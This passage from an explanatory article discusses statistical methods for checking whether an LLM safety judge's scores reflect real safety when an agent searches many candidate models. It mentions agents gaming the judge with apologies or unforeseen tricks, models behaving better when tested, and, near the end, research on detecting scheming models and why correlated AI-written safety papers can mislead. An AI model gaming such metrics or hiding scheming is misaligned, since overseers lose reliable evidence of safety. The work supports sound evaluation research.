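| | Current model | Apologetic candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged by the judge, 50,000 answers | 20% | 17% |
| Average label minus verdict, 3,200 answers | 0 points | +3 points |
| Corrected harmful share | 20% | 20% |

The correction changes the estimated improvement from 3 points, give or take 0.5, to zero, give or take 2. The developer can turn each corrected improvement into a p-value and run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) on the p-values. BH then limits the share of selected candidates that are no better according to the labels.

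Labelling all 1,000 candidates this way would take 3.2 million labels. A developer might instead use the judge to choose 20 finalists and test only those on fresh prompts with labels, which would take about 67,000 labels. But the test would miss most small improvements. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests, a finalist needs a corrected gain of about 2.9 points, and one that really made the model 1 point safer would pass only about 3% of the time. Raising that chance to 50% would take about 25,000 labels per model.

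The judge also saves less labelling than one might expect. If 20% of a model's answers are harmful, the labels themselves have a standard deviation of 0.4, the same as that of the gap in this example, so the developer would do just as well without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the weight given to the verdicts, from none to the full weight used in the original method. Here the best weight is one half, which reduces the 3,200 labels to about 2,400. A better judge saves more, and with WildGuard's error rates on ordinary responses in the test by Eiras and colleagues, the original method would need about 1,800. A developer can also have both models answer the same prompts and label both answers, so that mistakes the judge makes on both cancel out.

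The method assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample from the same source as the rest, and that nobody has tuned the judge on those answers. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are not a random sample of everything the models wrote, because people read only the responses that another judge had flagged.

Labels can also diverge from safety. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human annotators are an unreliable gold standard, partly because of biases such as deferring to apparent authority. More careful reading would reduce that problem, but it would not help with a model that behaves better in tests than in deployment, because even perfect labels would describe only its test answers.

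### Reusing labels across candidates

Since each candidate writes its own answers, each needs its own labels. A developer may be tempted to measure the judge's error rates once, on the current model, and apply them to every candidate. The usual formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

harmful share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

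Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

The formula is correct if the judge has the same error rates on every model. When a developer uses it to compare two models, it divides the difference in their flagged shares by *J*. With a *J* of 0.8, the apologetic candidate's false gain of 3 points becomes 3.75. That adjustment would be right only if the whole gain were real and the judge had understated it.

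Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure on test questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge model, Mistral Large, was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) but better on Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates moved the estimate further from the truth, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and the whole 95% interval (19 to 49 points behind) favored the wrong model.

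Using separate labels for each model corrected the direction of the estimated difference but not its size. With Mistral Large as the judge, PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that still excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler advises serious doubt about every estimator when the judge is this poor. He also recommends checking whether *J* differs between the models before sharing error rates, although passing that check is not enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the data were compatible with equal values of *J*, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

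*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small labelled set and uses them in a hypothesis test that limits false positives. In a sweep, that test would protect against false claims about safety only if the estimated rates were accurate for the candidate being tested.

Another shortcut is to remove a known bias statistically, for example by adjusting verdicts for the length of the answer. This assumes that the feature is unrelated to what the developer wants to measure. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested the assumption on news summaries, where people, too, tended to give longer summaries higher scores. The task was to recover the best few summaries of each article. Adjusting for length lowered the success rate from 0.52 to 0.43, because it removed information about real quality along with the bias. A developer who adjusted a safety metric for apologies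 would run the same risk, since models often apologise when they really do refuse.

### Labelling candidates instead of answers

A method called conformal selection uses labels to learn how often high-scoring candidates turn out to be no safer. The developer draws some candidates at random from the sweep and measures the true improvement of each. Every remaining candidate, with a measured improvement of *D*, then gets the p-value

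(1 + number of labelled candidates that are no safer and score at least *D*)/(1 + number of labelled candidates).

Running BH on these p-values limits the expected share of selected candidates that are no safer, whatever the relation between the metric and safety.

In the sweep where 400 of 1,000 candidates contain apologies and none is safer, a random 200 would include about 80 apologetic ones. A typical apologetic candidate among the other 800 would score lower than about 40 of those 80, so its p-value would be about 41/201, or 0.20. BH would nearly always correctly select nothing.

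However, with 200 labelled candidates, no p-value can be lower than 1/201, so at a 5% target BH can select from the other 800 only if at least 80 pass together. Measuring the improvement of each of the 200 candidates to within about a point would take about 640,000 labels in total. The labelled candidates must also be a random draw from the same pool as the others. If the agent later proposes new candidates and learns to exploit the judge better, the old labels will understate how often a high score is false.

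### Negative controls

Sometimes a developer can learn about the divergence without measuring safety, by testing changes that cannot affect safety. Epidemiologists often use a similar method. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people had 18% fewer flu hospitalisations after the flu season, but they also had 17% fewer for injuries. A flu vaccine cannot prevent injuries, so the researchers concluded that the two groups differed in other ways, such as how much they looked after their health.

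Injury is a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect is zero and any apparent effect measures error. According to Shi and colleagues, a good negative control must be unaffected by the treatment, share its source of bias with the result of interest, and be common enough to give a reasonably precise estimate. Researchers must justify the choice from subject knowledge, because the data alone cannot confirm it.

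In a safety sweep, a negative control would be a placebo candidate that changes the model's answers without changing how harmful they are. Retraining the current model with a new random seed comes close to having no effect on safety, but it is a poor placebo because it introduces no new features that the judge could score wrongly, so it would measure little besides noise. A better placebo rewrites the current model's answers with apologies, in a different format or at a different length, while people check that the content stays equally harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran this kind of negative control on a judge model by adding apologies, and Eiras and colleagues did so by turning answers into stories.

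### Calibrating the p-values

Schuemie and colleagues' method, empirical calibration, uses a large set of negative controls, typically 50 to 100, to estimate how the systematic error varies. Applied to a sweep, it assumes that each placebo's divergence is drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A placebo has no true improvement, so its measured improvement follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² + *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. The developer chooses the μ and σ that make the observed placebo results most probable. If the placebos' measured gains average 2 points with a standard deviation of 1.08, and *s* is 0.4 for each, then μ is 2 and σ is √(1.08² − 0.4²), or about 1.

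A real candidate with no true improvement should then look like another draw from the same distribution, so its calibrated p-value is

*p* = 1 − Φ((*D* − μ)/√(σ² + *s*²)).

For a candidate with a measured gain of 3 points and noise of 0.4, the ordinary test statistic is 3/0.4, or 7.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain. The calibrated statistic is (3 − 2)/√(1 + 0.16), or 0.93, which gives a p-value of 0.18, meaning that about one placebo in six would show a gain at least as large.

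Collecting more data no longer makes such a candidate look convincing:

| Noise *s* (points) | Ordinary statistic | Calibrated statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1.00 |

With a gain of 3 points, the candidate is only one standard deviation above the average placebo, so its calibrated statistic cannot exceed 1. With noise of 0.4, a candidate would need a gain of about 6.2 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 before calibration.

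Calibrated results still need correction for multiple testing. Schuemie and colleagues applied both methods to flu vaccine data that they reanalysed each month, with each analysis adding to the risk of a false alarm by chance. Correcting for systematic error made more difference than correcting for the repeated tests, but they recommend doing both.

### A cohort study with 22 negative controls

*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (Curman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a multiple-testing correction can do on its own. Using medical records, they compared 399,615 patients with a recorded stress diagnosis to the same number of similar patients without one. They tested eight skin diseases, so they used a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.00625.

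They also tested 22 conditions and procedures that stress should not affect, such as ingrowing nails and a deviated nasal septum. With a threshold of 0.00625 and no systematic error, the expected number of false positives is about 0.14. Ten passed the threshold before empirical calibration, and none passed after it.

One of the eight skin diseases, hidradenitis suppurativa, had also passed. It causes painful lumps under the skin, and patients with recorded stress developed it at a rate 20% higher than the others (95% interval 13% to 27%). The ordinary test statistic is about 6. Based on the negative controls, errors alone would usually produce differences between −12% and +18%. After calibration, the estimate was 17%, with an interval from 0 to 37% and a p-value of 0.049, which is above the corrected threshold.

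The fall from ten false positives to none is weaker evidence for calibration than it looks. Curman and colleagues tested the same 22 controls they had used to fit the error distribution, so the distribution was bound to fit those controls fairly well. A fairer test would leave out one control at a time, fit the distribution to the others, and check whether the omitted control passed. Schuemie and colleagues report that earlier tests of this kind supported the method.

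Depression and burns, which both have an established link to stress, remained clearly associated with it after calibration, so calibration did not remove the false positives by making every result insignificant.

Curman and colleagues chose only two of the negative controls in advance, appendix removal and age-related hearing loss, and added the other 20 after peer review. Neither of the original two was significant. With those alone, the study would have appeared to pass its own check for bias, and the result for hidradenitis suppurativa would have looked much more secure. Researchers who add controls after seeing the main results may choose them in a biased way, but here the added controls weakened the evidence for the study's only positive finding.

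Researchers can also include controls in a large sweep from the start. In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) compared 17 treatments for depression on 22 outcomes in four databases, producing 17,718 estimates. They included 52 negative controls and made positive controls from them by adding simulated cases, so that the true rate was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high in one group. Their results agreed with four of five findings from clinical trials.

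An AI developer could make a positive control by replacing one in ten of the current model's harmful answers with a plain refusal. If 20% of the answers were harmful, the true improvement would be 2 percentage points. A metric that missed most of this change would be useless for finding improvements of that size.

### When calibration fails

Calibration assumes that the candidate's divergence comes from the same distribution as the controls' divergences. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming there is no systematic error.

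Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated studies of 50,000 patients in which an unmeasured factor distorted the result. Without calibration, 95% intervals contained the true effect 31% of the time. Calibrating with five negative controls that the same factor also distorted raised this to between 79% and 91%, mainly by making the intervals four to five times as wide. Calibrating with controls that the factor did not affect raised it only to 36%. In that case, the developer of a safety metric would see little distortion in the controls and conclude that the divergence was small.

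A search for high scores makes the wrong controls especially likely. Suppose the placebos have an average divergence of 2 points and a spread of 1, but an agent finds an 8-point trick that the developer never thought to include among them. The calibrated statistic is about 5.6, so the trick passes even the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests. The developer could make the placebos more comparable by having an agent search for them too. The agent would try to raise the metric by rewriting the current model's answers, and people would reject any rewrite that changed the harm. But rewriting answers cannot reproduce every change that training can make, such as a change in how well the model recognises a test.

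Calibration also assumes that the divergence follows a bell curve. The Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests is a probability of 1 in 20,000, and 50 or 100 placebos provide almost no evidence about events that rare. If the divergence is heavy-tailed, the calibrated p-values of the highest-scoring candidates will be far too small.

### A limit on the divergence

A developer who cannot estimate the distribution of *B* may still be able to say that it is at most *b* for every candidate. Testing against *b* instead of zero, as described earlier, gives the p-value

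*p* = 1 − Φ((*D* − *b*)/*s*).

BH on these p-values limits the error about safety. The difficulty is to justify *b*.

One way is to limit the share of harmful answers that the judge can miss. Suppose labels show that 20% of the current model's answers are harmful, and the judge also flags 20%. If the judge never misses more than 10% of a model's harmful answers, then any candidate that is no safer will have at least 18% of its answers flagged, since wrongly flagged harmless answers can only add to that figure. A candidate with a metric effect above 2 points must therefore be safer. In general, if *h* is the current model's harmful share, *f* its flagged share and *r* the highest possible miss rate,

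*b* = *f* − (1 − *r*)*h*.

This uses labels on the current model and a claim about the judge, but needs no labels for each candidate.

The claim about the judge has to cover the worst case, though. When Eiras and colleagues turned answers into stories, WildGuard missed 6 of 50 harmful ones, or 12%, which would make *b* 2.4 points. But a judge with a true miss rate of 22% could miss only 6 in a sample of 50, and that rate would make *b* about 4.5 points. The HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the stories, which would make *b* 7.2 points. An agent might also find a style that makes the judge miss more harmful answers than any style the researchers tried.

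The developer can allow for doubt about the limit. If the limit has a probability δ of being wrong, independently of the noise in the sweep, the false discovery rate about safety is at most *q* + δ. With a target *q* of 5% and a δ of 5%, the bound is 10%.

If people disagree about *b*, the developer can report the largest *b* at which a candidate would still pass. This is about 1.6 points for the apologetic candidate, given its gain of 3 points, noise of 0.37 and the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests. Anyone who thinks the judge could overrate apologies by more than that should not accept the result.

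Curman and colleagues used similar reasoning to defend a negative result. They had found almost no link between recorded stress and atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema. Unrecorded stress among many of the comparison patients could have hidden a real effect. But they calculated that hiding a 30% increase in risk would require 91% of the comparison patients to have had serious unrecorded stress. That is implausible, so unrecorded stress is not a plausible explanation for missing an effect of that size.

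### A second instrument

A second judge or benchmark also adds outside information, but it removes only the divergence the two instruments do not share. The hidden benchmarks and Petri audits in Anthropic's August study were useful because they tested models differently from the benchmarks the agents had optimised.

If each judge's divergence has a standard deviation of β across candidates, and any two judges' divergences have a correlation of *c*, then averaging *k* judges leaves a divergence with a standard deviation of

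β√(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, this approaches β√*c*, the part that all the judges share. The next table uses the earlier model with τ = β = 1 and unlimited data, and gives the share of the candidates improving the metric that are no safer:

| Judges averaged | Independent divergences | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 21% |

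Ten judges reduce the errors by more than half if their divergences are independent. But if the divergences have a correlation of 0.6, a developer gains little from adding a second judge and almost nothing from adding more after the tenth.

The developer cannot find *c* by comparing the judges. Two judges that rank the candidates similarly may both be detecting real safety, or they may be making the same mistakes, as the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often did. Human labels on some of the candidates would help distinguish these explanations, but most of the information about *c* would then come from the labels.

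In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues extended this problem from judges to whole bodies of research. They consider an AI agent that writes ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the papers were independent, ten such results would make scheming very unlikely. But the papers might all rest on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

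Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Each paper that tests the model will find no sign of scheming if it is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of missing the scheming if it is. If the papers are independent, ten clean results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case every paper will find nothing whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten results then reduce the probability only to about 9%, and a hundred more such papers would hardly change it.

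Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and research projects may share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may remain unknown. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly if a new model acquires an ability that many earlier papers assumed models lacked.

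They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most fields, later experience exposes such errors, but in AI safety research the first clear evidence might come only after a developer has deployed a dangerous model.

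Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about what could go wrong, but they do not measure how strongly the errors in real research are correlated. They suggest an experiment that could help, in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, working with AI assistance, would try to find them. The organisers would know how many errors were hidden, so these errors would act as positive controls for the review process. The share found would probably overestimate the share of real errors that the process would catch, because a team can plant only the kinds of mistake that it or its agent can think of.
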